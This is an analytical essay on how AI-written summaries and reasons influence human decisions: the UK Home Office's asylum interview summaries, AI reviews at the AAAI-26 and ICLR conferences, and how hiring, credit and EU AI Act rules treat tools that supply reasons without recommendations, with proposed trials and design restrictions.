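Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries from live use. Open Rights Group obtained the results through freedom of information requests and with the help of two MPs. *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, from the immigration law information service EIN, gives the figures in the full report. The specialists failed 22% of the summaries at a first review. At a second review, they examined 56 and failed 30, or 15% of the original 203.

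*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 45 summaries failed the first review and 139 passed. The other 19 neither passed nor failed, presumably because reviewers flagged them for a second look. Adding these to the 45 failures gives 64 candidates for the second review, eight more than the specialists examined, so the 15% could rise slightly.

Open Rights Group calls this checking "dip sampling", or spot checks. Neither its summary of the investigation nor the accounts by EIN and Illingworth explain how the specialists chose the 203. If they began with summaries that looked doubtful, the failure rate across all summaries would be lower.

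| | 2024 pilot | April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All, before use | 203 |
| Summaries that failed | 9% | 22% at first review, 15% at second |
| Could missing information alone fail a summary? | Yes | No |

Open Rights Group points out that both later rates are higher than 9%, but they are not directly comparable with that figure because the specialists changed their standards. After the rollout, a summary failed if they judged it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scored it two or below for factual consistency. According to Illingworth, they also scored whether it left out the most important facts, but a summary could not fail because of a poor score on this.

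The new standard is therefore more lenient about omissions. A specialist might call a summary not useful if it had a serious gap, but an accurate summary that explains the general claim well could pass even if it left out the fact the claim depends on. The standard may be stricter in another way, because an accurate summary can still be unhelpful. Some of the 45 failures may have been harmless.

Open Rights Group reports that the specialists checked just 0.3% of the summaries produced in those months. The true share is probably higher. The group estimated that the Home Office processed 70,000 cases, using an average of 17,515 a month over four months, but the tool became operational only on 27 April, and a case handled in a given month does not necessarily produce a new summary. In September 2025, 62,171 cases in the whole system were waiting for an initial decision, fewer than the 70,000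 in the group's estimate.

The share of summaries checked has little effect on how precisely the failure rate can be estimated. A random sample of 203 would put the 22% within about six points of the true figure, whether the tool had written 20,000 summaries or 70,000. The share matters much more for protecting claimants. In the pilot, specialists removed every bad summary they found before anyone used it. If 15% of live summaries are unfit for use and specialists check even one in a hundred, nearly all of the unfit ones reach a caseworker unchecked.

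Caseworkers can report problems to an inbox, but Illingworth found that it received seven reports in four months. The search tool now gets less scrutiny than the summaries. EIN reports that the minister responsible confirmed in August that testing of the tool had stopped.

### The legal opinion

In February 2026, the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson completed a legal opinion on both tools, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026). Open Rights Group, a campaigning organisation, commissioned the opinion, which is a legal argument and does not bind any court.

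They mainly argue that the tools create new text instead of organising the evidence, and so "funnel, filter and regurgitate" facts that caseworkers have a legal duty to consider. They cite a Court of Appeal judgment that everything capable of bearing on an asylum claim must be given its due weight. A decision may be unlawful if the summary leaves out a relevant fact and the caseworker relies on it without fully examining the transcript, or if the decision rests on a factual error in the summary.

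The barristers do not argue that every use of the tools is unlawful, and they accept that no such problem arises if a caseworker uses a summary but still properly considers all the source material. They argue that the Home Office has a duty to find out how accurate the tools are and how they affect decisions, and that fairness requires it to tell claimants about the AI and show them its output. They also raise data protection and equality concerns.

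The barristers' opinion is wrong about how the pilot measured quality. They criticise the Home Office for checking whether a similar proportion of decisions had the same outcome in both groups, but the Home Office appears to have compared how many decisions passed a quality review. That is a better measure, though still a limited one. The barristers' broader criticism is sound, because neither comparison shows whether the summaries included the important facts.

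As an alternative, they suggest a tool that labels the transcript, for example by listing the paragraphs in which a claimant describes torture. This would be a highlight instead of a summary, so caseworkers would read the claimant's own words. But when software left a cancer unmarked on a mammogram, radiologists were more likely to miss it. A caseworker might likewise miss a paragraph that the tool didn't list.

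### A fictional credibility finding

In a fictional example, a claimant says that the police arrested her at an opposition rally. Early in the interview, she dates the arrest to March, but later she dates the rally to April. When the interviewer asks about this, she explains in answer 88 that the interpreter converted one date from her country's calendar but not the other.

The AI summary reads: "The claimant was arrested at an opposition rally. She dated the arrest to March and the rally to April." Both sentences match what she told the interviewer, but the summary omits answer 88.

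Under UK law, the caseworker must first decide whether it is more likely than not that she holds a political opinion, or has another relevant characteristic, that would cause her to fear persecution, and that she does fear it. Suppose the caseworker puts this at 60%, or odds of 1.5, based on the rest of the evidence, and that an unexplained conflict like this one is half as common in true accounts as in false ones. The odds then fall to 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, a probability of 43%, and her claim fails. If the caseworker reads answer 88 and accepts it, the conflict is not evidence either way, so the probability stays at 60% and the caseworker goes on to consider what would happen if she returned.

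A specialist who checked each sentence of this summary against the transcript would find no factual error, so the summary could pass under the standard used after the rollout. The claimant would probably notice the missing explanation, but she never sees the summary. She can appeal if the Home Office refuses her claim, and a judge may correct the mistake, but only after she has waited for a hearing.

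### Can caseworkers save time and still read everything?

The Home Office replies that this should not happen, because the caseworker will have read answer 88. Norris (2026), in another answer titled *Asylum*, told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence specific to a claimant before they decide, and cannot use the tool to decide a claim. If caseworkers always follow this rule, they meet the barristers' main condition.

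The barristers find it hard to see how the tool could save any time if caseworkers also considered all the source material. Illingworth argues more precisely that, because the 23 minutes came from time spent reviewing the transcript, the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces that review.

Caseworkers could save time with a summary and still read the whole transcript, because the summary might replace a second reading instead of the first. Asylum interviews last about two hours. If people speak at 150 words a minute and an interpreter repeats everything, the English transcript has about 9,000 words. At 240 words a minute, reading it takes 38 minutes. Caseworkers with summaries spent about 49 minutes on a transcript, which is enough for one full reading and some checking. Those without summaries spent 72 minutes, which is enough for nearly two readings. On these assumptions,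 the Home Office's claims are compatible.

There is some evidence that this happened. Caseworkers in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. In Tuckett's survey, 73% reported that their unit always or often used "interview-decide", in which the interviewer also decides the claim and so would already have heard the claimant's account. Some people in the pilot saved little time because the summary gave no references, which suggests that they were going back to the transcript.

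But 49 minutes is an average, and reading a 12,000-word transcript once would take all of that time. The Home Office does not report whether caseworkers read every page. They also work under pressure to decide quickly. In the survey by Tuckett, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, 84% of 252 caseworkers believed that senior managers prioritised the quantity of their work, while 2% believed they prioritised its quality. The inspection report also describes a Home Office review of 47 decisions to grant asylum, which found that 37 contained too little evidence to support a decision. Nearly all of this predates the rollout of the summaries, so the tool did not cause these problems, but they make it risky to rely on a rule that caseworkers must read everything.

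Alsherif and Deen (2026) add in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that caseworkers are not required to check the AI's output against its source. A caseworker can read the whole transcript without comparing it with the summary, and may not notice that the summary included the conflicting dates but left out the explanation for them.

Reading everything would not remove the summary's influence either. One-sided search summaries changed people's attitudes even when the full results were on the same page, and summaries of product reviews had more effect when people read them before the reviews. A caseworker who reads the summary before the transcript may see answer 88 as an excuse for a contradiction they already believe is there. Meeting the barristers' condition may be enough to make a decision lawful, but it would not show that the summary had no effect on the decision.

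The time saved has not produced faster decisions overall. According to EIN, Open Rights Group found that the Home Office made about 42% fewer initial decisions per month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025. The average wait between interview and decision grew by 29%. Many other things could have caused these changes, so they do not show that the summaries slowed anyone down.

### Inspection, litigation and a possible trial

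Nobody has independently inspected the summaries in live use. Tuckett published the latest inspection of asylum casework in June 2026, but it covered June to December 2025, and only six of the caseworkers surveyed had ever used the summary tool. Inspectors found that the search tool varied in effectiveness and reliability, and that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters.

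The inspectorate may carry out a new inspection. It asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing its topics for next year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), but would not confirm which topics it was considering. The Home Office told WIRED that it had committed to publishing updated evaluations.

Open Rights Group believes the legal opinion "opens the way to legal challenges", according to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims*. Its October summary calls for the Home Office to suspend both tools and commission an audit, but does not mention a court case. Claimants would also find it hard to bring one, because the Home Office does not tell them that it used AI on their claim.

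A randomised trial could show whether the summaries change outcomes. The tool would summarise every interview, and a computer would randomly select the cases in which the caseworker saw the summary. All caseworkers would still have to read the transcript. If the Home Office is right about how caseworkers use the tool, claimants in the group without summaries would lose nothing except perhaps some time.

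The difference in grant rates between the groups would be Y(1,0) − Y(0,0). If half of claims succeed, detecting a five-percentage-point change would take about 1,560 cases in each group, as in the hospital trial suggested for patient summaries.

Since the tool would write summaries for both groups, specialists could grade them after the decisions without knowing which ones caseworkers had seen. Researchers could then measure the effect of bad summaries separately, which the pilot could not do. If 15% of summaries are bad, each group would need about 2,600 claims to detect a ten-point change in grant rates among the claims with bad summaries. The Home Office would have to reconsider any refusal that followed a serious error in the summary.

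Grant rates alone could miss the harm, because summaries might cause wrongful refusals in some cases and wrongful grants in others. A panel of experienced caseworkers should decide a random sample of the claims from the full evidence, without seeing the summary or the original decision. If caseworkers who saw summaries disagreed with the panel more often than those who did not, the summaries would be making decisions worse, even if the grant rate stayed the same. The system could also record which pages of the transcript each caseworker opened and for how long. This would test the Home Office's reply much better than asking caseworkers whether they had read everything.

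## AI peer reviews without scores

A large scientific conference decides on thousands of papers in a few months, so it could measure the effect of AI-written reasons more easily than the asylum system. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, AAAI-26, about twice as many as the year before. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside its human reviews.

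The system used OpenAI's GPT-5 to examine each paper's argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in separate steps. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The finished review contained a synopsis, a summary of the assessment and detailed lists of strengths and weaknesses, but no score or recommendation to accept or reject. The whole batch took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper.

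AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) calls its AI review, which gives no scores, a "factual review" and leaves subjective judgements to people. But calling a missing comparison a weakness is a judgement, and a review with two strengths and nine weaknesses may imply rejection. The FAQ also says the AI follows the same guidelines as human reviewers, which recommend a summary paragraph that opens with "the overall conclusion of the review". An AI review that did this would come close to making a recommendation.

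### Who read the AI reviews before deciding

AAAI-26 reviewed papers in two phases. In Phase 1, each paper had at least two human reviews and an AI review. A senior committee member then recommended whether the paper should go on to Phase 2, and an area chair made a further recommendation. AAAI let both read the AI review as soon as it was ready, and instructed senior members to read all the reviews before deciding.

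Ordinary reviewers saw the AI review later, after they had written their own, and could then revise their text and ratings. They saw it when the decision came out if the conference rejected the paper in Phase 1, and otherwise in Phase 2, when authors began responding to the reviews. At the end of the Phase 2 discussion, senior members and area chairs also received an AI summary of where the reviews agreed and differed.

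Authors could rebut the AI review only if their paper reached Phase 2, because AAAI rejects papers in Phase 1 without an author response. If the AI misread a table, only the senior member or the area chair could catch the error before the paper was rejected in Phase 1.

They would also have had to notice what the AI review left out. Biswas and colleagues tested the system by planting 783 errors in copies of earlier papers. The final reviews identified 64% of them, compared with 43% for reviews written from a single prompt. Of the 154 errors about a paper's significance, the step that examined significance caught 53%, but the final reviews identified only 45%. The system therefore found at least 13 of these errors and then dropped them from its final review. A senior member who reads a long list of small weaknesses might reasonably assume that the AI would have mentioned a large one.

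### What the survey measured

Biswas and colleagues' survey received 5,834 responses, 2,009 of them about AI reviews and the rest about human reviews. Committee members gave 1,434 of the responses about AI reviews. Among committee respondents, 13.8% agreed that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, 55.6% disagreed, and the rest were neutral.

Answering the survey was voluntary, and the committee had over 28,000 members, so at most about 5% of them answered about an AI review. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that those who answered may differ from those who did not. The answers therefore don't justify concluding that the AI reviews had little influence.

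Most respondents also had little opportunity to be influenced by the AI reviews. Of the 1,434 responses, 1,305 came from ordinary reviewers, who received the questionnaire at the same time as the AI review. At that point, the Phase 1 rejections had already been decided, and discussion of the other papers had not started. Senior members and area chairs, who read the AI reviews before deciding on Phase 1 papers, gave only 117 and 12 responses, or 9% of the total.

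Some people may have changed their minds without noticing the AI's influence. A reviewer who reads the AI's complaint about a weak experiment, and later finds the results unconvincing, may believe they formed that opinion independently. On a five-point scale, respondents rated AI reviews 0.61 higher than human ones for raising points they had not considered. Among committee members, 46.6% said the AI had found concerns that a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching. These points may have been too minor to change anyone's evaluation, since respondents also complained that the AI overemphasised small issues.

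The biggest problem is that every paper had an AI review, so there is no control group and nobody can tell which papers would have had a different outcome without the AI review. If people reported their own reactions accurately, even the 13.8% might matter, because the same share of 22,977 papers would be about 3,200. However, a changed evaluation may not change a decision.

### A randomized trial of AI feedback on reviews

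A year earlier, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) had run an experiment with a control group, described in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly divided papers into three groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would receive AI feedback. An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system sent them suggestions for improving it. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see the suggestions, and the reviewer could ignore them.

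The AI commented on the review without assessing the paper. It looked for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. For example, when a reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, the AI pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3. The AI did not see the reviewer's scores and was instructed to ignore comments about scores.

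| | With AI feedback | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who revised their review | 26.6% | 9.4% |
| Reviewers who changed a score before authors responded | 8.1% | 7.5% |
| Reviewers who changed a score after authors responded | 31.7% | 30.6% |
| Papers accepted | 32.3% | 30.8% |

The 26.6% covers the 18,946 reviews that received feedback. Another 3,521 reviews in the feedback group received none, mostly because the AI found nothing to improve. These are 16% of the group, though the paper gives 7.9%, which is their share of all the reviews in the trial. If they were revised about as often as reviews in the control group, assigning a review to receive feedback raised the revision rate by about 14 percentage points instead of 17, which is still a large effect. Two researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version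 89% of the time. The reviewers had adopted most of the suggestions in these cases, so the figure does not describe revisions in general.

The average change in scores did not differ significantly between the groups. Slightly more reviewers with feedback changed a score before authors responded, a statistically significant difference. The two results are compatible if some reviewers raised their scores and others lowered them.

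Acceptance rates did not differ significantly either. In *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, Zou and Thakkar consider this consistent with the tool's purpose of improving discussion rather than arguing for or against papers. But the trial could not rule out a modest effect. With roughly 7,700 papers in the feedback group and 3,850 in the control group, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.3 percentage points to a rise of about 3.3. The feedback group also included papers where only half of the reviews were due to receive feedback, which would dilute any effect.

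The trial is good evidence that AI comments can change what reviewers write without changing their decisions much. It is weak evidence about AAAI-26, because the AI there gave senior members new reasons to like or dislike the paper itself.

### Reviewers' accounts of the feedback

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 of the ICLR reviewers and interviewed nine of them for *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* One reviewer described making "Some language changes, but not my decisions", which fits the trial's results. Others ignored the suggestions because they found them redundant or too focused on wording. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise. On average, the reviewers did not report feeling less ownership of their reviews or less accountability for them, though a survey of 51 people could miss a small change.

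A survey of reviewers gave more than twice the revision rate found in the conference's records. In the survey, 78.4% said they had intended to revise their review and 56.9% said they had done so. The records showed that only 26.6% of reviews with feedback in the trial were revised. Chen and colleagues recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and flyers, which may have attracted people who had engaged with the tool. Some respondents may also have misremembered, or counted tiny edits that the trial ignored. Revising a review is a simple action that people should be able to recall, so a survey about whether an AI review changed someone's opinion could be at least as far off, in either direction.

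### Four ratings from one AI critique

Reading the same AI text might also make reviewers agree more. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) reports a small demonstration with a paper that ICLR rejected in 2025. The original four reviewers rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four new people read the same AI critique, which had no rating, and gave the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. On ICLR's scale, a 5 is just below the threshold for acceptance and a 6 is just above it.

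Wang and colleagues suggest that the detailed critique, which listed many strengths and weaknesses, may have anchored everyone near the borderline. Two of the four never opened the paper, so they had only the critique to judge by.

At least part of the change has a simpler explanation, however. Wang and colleagues chose this paper partly because its reviewers had disagreed so much. Such wide disagreement was probably due in part to chance, so four new reviewers would probably have disagreed less even if they had worked independently. The demonstration used only one paper and had no group that read it without the critique, so it can only illustrate how shared text might narrow disagreement.

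An AI critique without a score does not necessarily lead readers to the score the AI would have given. When Wang and colleagues asked the AI to rate the paper from its own critique, it gave an 8, meaning "accept, good paper". Three of the four human readers put the same paper just below the acceptance threshold. They may have had higher standards than the AI or given more weight to the listed weaknesses.

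Agreement is helpful if the critique has found a real flaw that some reviewers would have missed. But conferences use several reviewers partly because their separate mistakes tend to cancel out. If the errors of n reviewers have an average correlation of ρ, their average rating is only as reliable as that of

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent reviewers. With four reviewers and a correlation of 0.5, this is 4 / 2.5 = 1.6. A shared critique that raised the correlation this far would cost the conference more than half the benefit of having four reviewers, while the close ratings made the decision look more certain.

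AAAI-26 reduced this risk by having reviewers write their own reviews first. It could still arise when they revised their ratings, or if the AI misjudged many papers in the same way. The most common complaint in the survey's written comments was that the AI judged novelty and significance poorly. Such a bias would not cancel out across papers, because one system reviewed them all.

### Withholding AI reviews at random

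AAAI is continuing the pilot for its 2027 conference, so it has another chance to directly measure how AI reviews influence decisions. It could generate an AI review for every paper but, for a random half, withhold the review from the committee until after the decision. Authors in both groups would eventually receive the same feedback.

The simplest measure to compare between the groups is the share of papers that go on to Phase 2. Since the AI gives no recommendation, the difference is Y(1,0) − Y(0,0), the effect of reasons alone. A conference with as many papers as AAAI-26 could reliably detect a change of about two percentage points if the decisions were independent.

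But the overall rate could stay the same if favourable AI reviews helped some papers and unfavourable ones hurt others. The conference should therefore have people outside the committee, or a separate AI system, grade how favourable each AI review is, including the withheld ones. In this fictional example, half of the reviews are favourable:

| Share of papers that reach Phase 2 | AI review shown | AI review withheld |
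|---|---|---|
| Favourable AI review | 60% | 55% |
| Unfavourable AI review | 30% | 35% |
| All papers | 45% | 45% |

Even when the committee cannot see the AI reviews, the acceptance rate is 20 percentage points higher for papers with favourable reviews than for other papers, because the reviews and the committee's decisions partly reflect the same qualities. When the committee can see the reviews, the gap is 30 points. The extra 10 points are the reviews' influence, which does not show up in the overall acceptance rate.

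Papers also compete for places, so a favourable AI review that helps one paper in a senior member's batch may push out another whose AI review the conference withheld. This would exaggerate the difference between the groups. Senior members might also start looking for the kinds of weakness the AI reviews often mention in papers without an AI review, which would shrink the difference. Assigning whole batches to one group or the other would reduce both problems but make the estimate somewhat less precise.

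The conference could test whether AI reviews narrow disagreement by comparing the spread of reviewers' ratings before and after the Phase 2 discussion. It would need to randomise again at the start of Phase 2, because the AI reviews may already have changed which papers reached that phase.

None of these comparisons would show whether the decisions got better. To find out, experts could thoroughly check a random sample of papers after the decisions and record any serious errors. If the committee accepted more papers with errors the AI review had missed when it had seen the review than when it had not, the omissions would be misleading the committee, as missing marks seemed to mislead people reading mammograms. The same check would show how often the committee rejected sound papers after reading a mistaken AI criticism.

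## What restricting explanations would involve

A conference can withhold AI reviews from half of its committee because it sets its own rules. Employers, lenders and public authorities must follow laws on automated decisions. Lawmakers wrote most of those laws with scores and recommendations in mind, so the laws often don't cover a tool that supplies only reasons.

### One hiring tool under four laws

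Suppose an employer uses AI to read each applicant's CV and interview transcript and write half a page for the recruiter, with no score, ranking or recommendation. A plain version would summarize the applicant's career, while an assessing version would list their strengths and weaknesses for the job.

| Does the law apply? | Plain version | Assessing version |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Probably not | Only if it labels applicants and the label dominates the decision |
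| GDPR, Article 22 | Unlikely if a recruiter really decides | Possibly, if the recruiter relies on it heavily |
| UK, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Only without meaningful human involvement | Only without meaningful human involvement |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Probably exempt | Yes, from December 2027 |

New York City requires an annual bias audit, and notice to candidates, for hiring tools that produce "simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation". The city's rules also count rankings and tags, such as a label that assigns a skill to a candidate. Half a page of prose is none of these, although "strong communicator" in the assessing version might count as a tag. Even then, the law applies only if the employer uses the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A recruiter who also looked briefly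 at the CV can claim not to have used the output in any of these ways.

Employers largely judge for themselves whether the law covers them, which makes it hard to enforce. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

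The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and significantly affect someone. In the SCHUFA case (2023), a bank refused a woman a loan after a German credit agency calculated the probability that she would repay. The EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. The court reasoned that people would lose protection if the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision.

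A recruiter can draw as strongly on half a page about a candidate's weaknesses as on a probability. But the judgment concerned a probability, and a court would have to extend it to cover text that doesn't recommend a decision.

In the UK, the 2025 Act replaced the equivalent GDPR article. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and one factor to consider is how far profiling produced the decision. A recruiter's bulk approval of the AI's rejections would probably not count as meaningful involvement. With a summary-only tool, the recruiter has no recommendation to approve and must decide, so the employer can nearly always point to a human decision, however little of the file the recruiter read.

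### Preparatory tasks under the EU AI Act

The AI Act classes AI for recruiting and selecting people as high-risk and imposes duties of testing, documentation and human oversight. Article 6(3) exempts a system that only performs a preparatory task for someone else's assessment. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, which means processing personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability or performance at work.

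The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples from hiring. Software that displays an unaltered employment history may fall outside the rules altogether, and a tool that organises CVs in a searchable database is exempt. A tool that makes qualitative judgements about suitability is high-risk even if a person makes the decision. This includes the assessing version, which probably also profiles applicants. The plain version falls between these examples because it rewrites the employment history without openly judging it.

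The draft's nearest example is an asylum tool that writes "neutral summaries for the file". The European Commission would exempt it if it does not suggest outcomes or next steps, assess credibility, add anything to the applicant's statements or link them to the law. The Act does not bind the UK's Home Office, but these conditions are a good description of the kind of tool it uses. They would also exempt the fictional credibility finding's summary, which reported the claimant's two conflicting dates but omitted her explanation in answer 88.

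Other parts of the draft suggest a stricter reading. An AI system materially influences an asylum case if it highlights inconsistencies or prioritises issues, and a summary that puts the two dates side by side arguably does both. A tool that files documents is exempt only if it neither omits any nor ranks them by importance. Every summary omits things, so it is unclear how one could be "neutral" by that standard.

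Under the draft, the exemption also assumes that the output of a preparatory task will have very little impact on the assessment that follows. A summary meets that condition only if Y(1,0) − Y(0,0), the difference it makes to decisions when there is no recommendation, is very small. However, providers classify their own tools and can do so without measuring this difference.

An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has made the exemption slightly harder to scrutinise. Providers who use the exemption must still register the tool and name the condition they rely on. But under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they no longer have to include a short summary of their grounds when they register. Authorities can still request the provider's full assessment.

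A tool exempted because its summaries count as preparatory also falls outside Article 14, which requires developers to ensure that the people overseeing a high-risk system can stay aware of automation bias. The article mentions systems that provide "information or recommendations" for human decisions, so its drafters saw that information alone can lead to overreliance.

The high-risk rules for hiring and asylum do not apply yet. The amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that this was partly because the technical standards were late. Tools already on the market by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Commission's guidelines may also change. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the final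 version is due by the end of 2026.

### Reasons owed to the person affected

Restricting the reasons shown to a recruiter before a hiring decision need not reduce what a rejected applicant is told afterwards. The recruiter uses reasons to decide, while laws that give people a right to reasons serve those affected by a decision, who need to know what to correct or contest.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people significantly affected by a decision the right to an explanation of its main elements and the AI's role in it. The guide *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the organisation using the system must provide this explanation, even when a person made the decision. Article 86 was not among the postponed parts of the Act, so it formally took effect in August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them start in December 2027. Applicants would probably struggle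 to use it before then, and they could not use it at all against an exempt summary tool.

US credit law shows how a restriction could conflict with a duty to explain. Under Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant how to request them. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, and the reasons must be ones it actually considered.

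Suppose a bank shows its loan officers a credit model's score but keeps AI explanations from them to protect their judgement. If the score leads to a refusal, the bank has to find out which factors lowered it so that it can notify the applicant, which means producing the explanation it kept from the officer. It could withhold the explanation until the officer has decided and then use it for the notice. But if the officer refused the loan for some other reason, the notice would be false. The officer should therefore record their own reasons before the system releases the explanation.

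With a summary-only tool, the officer makes the decision and can write the notice, so there is no direct conflict. But if the summary opens with the applicant's five months without work, the notice may give "temporary or irregular employment" as the reason without mentioning that the summary's emphasis contributed to the decision. Although the notice would be truthful, the applicant would not know to ask for the summary.

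### Guidance for judges and rules for models

Some institutions permit summaries and rely on the reader to check them. The October 2025 guidance for judges in England and Wales lists summarising large amounts of text as a potentially useful task for AI, but warns judges to make sure the summary is accurate. It advises against using AI for legal research. That year a tax tribunal judge, Christopher McNall, stated that he had used AI to summarise the documents in a dispute over disclosure. He wrote that he had treated the summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate.

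McNall's disclosure is a good example because it shows the losing side what to look for in an appeal. An accuracy check would have caught the "fever" that ChatGPT added to a chest X-ray report, but not the omission of answer 88.

EU courts may face a stricter rule. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, transcribing a hearing would not be high-risk, but using AI to then summarise the transcript or select the key arguments might be. A tool that builds a chronology from the evidence would fall outside the rules. Under the draft, AI can also help a judge apply the law "without recommending a judicial decision". This wording reflects the influence of reasons more clearly than the asylum example does.

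AI developers have written rules about emphasis for their models. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) forbids its models to steer users towards an agenda, such as by emphasising points selectively or omitting viewpoints. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (January 2026) says they should not create false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements. It lets Claude choose what to emphasise for compassionate reasons, as long as this does not mislead.

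Both rules mainly concern deliberate steering, whereas dropping answer 88 to keep a summary short involves no agenda or intent to deceive. The rules also describe how the companies want their models to behave, so a hospital or ministry would still have to test its own tool's output.

### Keeping generated text out of the file

The simplest restriction would be to let decision-makers see only original documents. This would prevent summaries that invent symptoms or turn complaints into praise. It would also remove written explanations like those that led people to misjudge moles when the AI was wrong.

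What people would lose under a restriction depends on what they would do instead. If a doctor has ten minutes and 50 pages of notes, the alternative to a summary is skimming, which is also selective. A ban would also remove helpful material, such as the summarised and visualised information that improved physicians' care plans, or the AI's reasons for its answers to the law school questions.

An organisation can enforce a ban on AI summaries in its own software but not on its employees' phones. UK inspectors found that asylum staff had used ChatGPT and Copilot inappropriately even without such a ban. If a ban leads more people to use these tools this way, it will replace summaries that auditors can inspect with ones that leave no record.

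Banning reasons while still allowing recommendations would be even worse, since people would see the answer with nothing to check it against. A ban on reasons makes most sense for short files, where reading everything takes little effort, and for readers who cannot judge the reasons.

### Allowing only linked quotations

A narrower rule would let AI select passages but not write anything. Each passage would be quoted word for word and linked to its place in the source. Software can compare every quotation with the original, so this rule would be easy to enforce. The European Commission already favours something similar for asylum. It would exempt a tool that highlights word-for-word differences between a person's statements without assessing whether they matter.

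Quotations stop a tool from changing the claimant's words but not from selecting them in a slanted way. A tool could quote the claimant saying "March" and then "April", link to both answers and still leave out the claimant's explanation for the difference. The caseworker might even trust this more than a paraphrase, because every word is the claimant's own.

Links help only if people follow them, and people rarely follow the ones in Google's AI summaries. Highlighted sources made students worse at rejecting a language model's wrong answers. Neither result is about professionals with a legal duty to read the file, who may well check more.

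One improvement would be for the tool to show the whole exchange around each quotation and search the rest of the transcript for anything the person said about the same point. The document would be longer and save less time, but the change would probably have caught answer 88, since the interviewer had asked about the dates directly.

### Requiring evidence on both sides

The restriction on content with the best experimental support is a rule that a system must give evidence for and against each option. It helped people resist the AI's mistakes in two experiments, one on house prices and one on illegal posts, but both compared it with a display that favoured one answer. Nobody has shown that it improves on an ordinary summary that tries to be fair.

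Requiring arguments on both sides also works badly for some files. If a loan applicant has a steady salary and has never missed a payment, a system that must find something negative will give a trivial point the same space as the salary. The opposite problem is that a system may offer only token arguments for one side when stronger ones exist. An inspector can't detect this by counting the arguments on each side, because a count doesn't show whether they are any good.

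The test for an implied recommendation, in which readers guess the system's answer with or without its evidence, could help with enforcement. If 75% of readers guess correctly from the file alone and 77% with the evidence, the display adds little slant. If the figure rises to 95%, an inspector would have to read some examples, because the display could be slanted or could have made a confusing file clearer. The test is fairer than counting because it does not penalise an honest display of a one-sided file, where readers can guess the answer anyway.

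### Deciding before the summary opens

Another option is to leave the summary unchanged but control when people see it. The software would show the summary only after the decision-maker had recorded a provisional judgement based on the file.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this kind of design in *To Trust or to Think* by asking 199 people to swap ingredients to make meals healthier, in most cases with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to click to see it. Taken together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and explanation immediately. The most effective designs were the least popular, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

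Later work with professionals suggests that deciding before seeing the AI's output makes people rely on it less but doesn't make them better at judging when it is right. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with AI help. Those who first recorded a provisional answer agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Among the primary care physicians in the skin disease experiment, the order made little difference to final accuracy.

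Deciding before seeing the AI's advice is therefore most useful where following wrong advice does more harm than ignoring correct advice. These experiments all involved recommendations, so applying their results to summaries is an extrapolation. The reason to think they might apply is that summaries of product reviews had less influence on people who had already read the reviews.

Deciding first did not slow the veterinary radiologists, but an X-ray takes far less time to read than an asylum transcript. On the earlier estimates, caseworkers without a summary spend about 34 minutes rereading and checking a transcript after reading it once in full. If they had to read the transcript and record a view before opening the summary, the summary could still shorten the rereading and checking. The Home Office could keep much of its time saving, and it says caseworkers must read all the evidence anyway.

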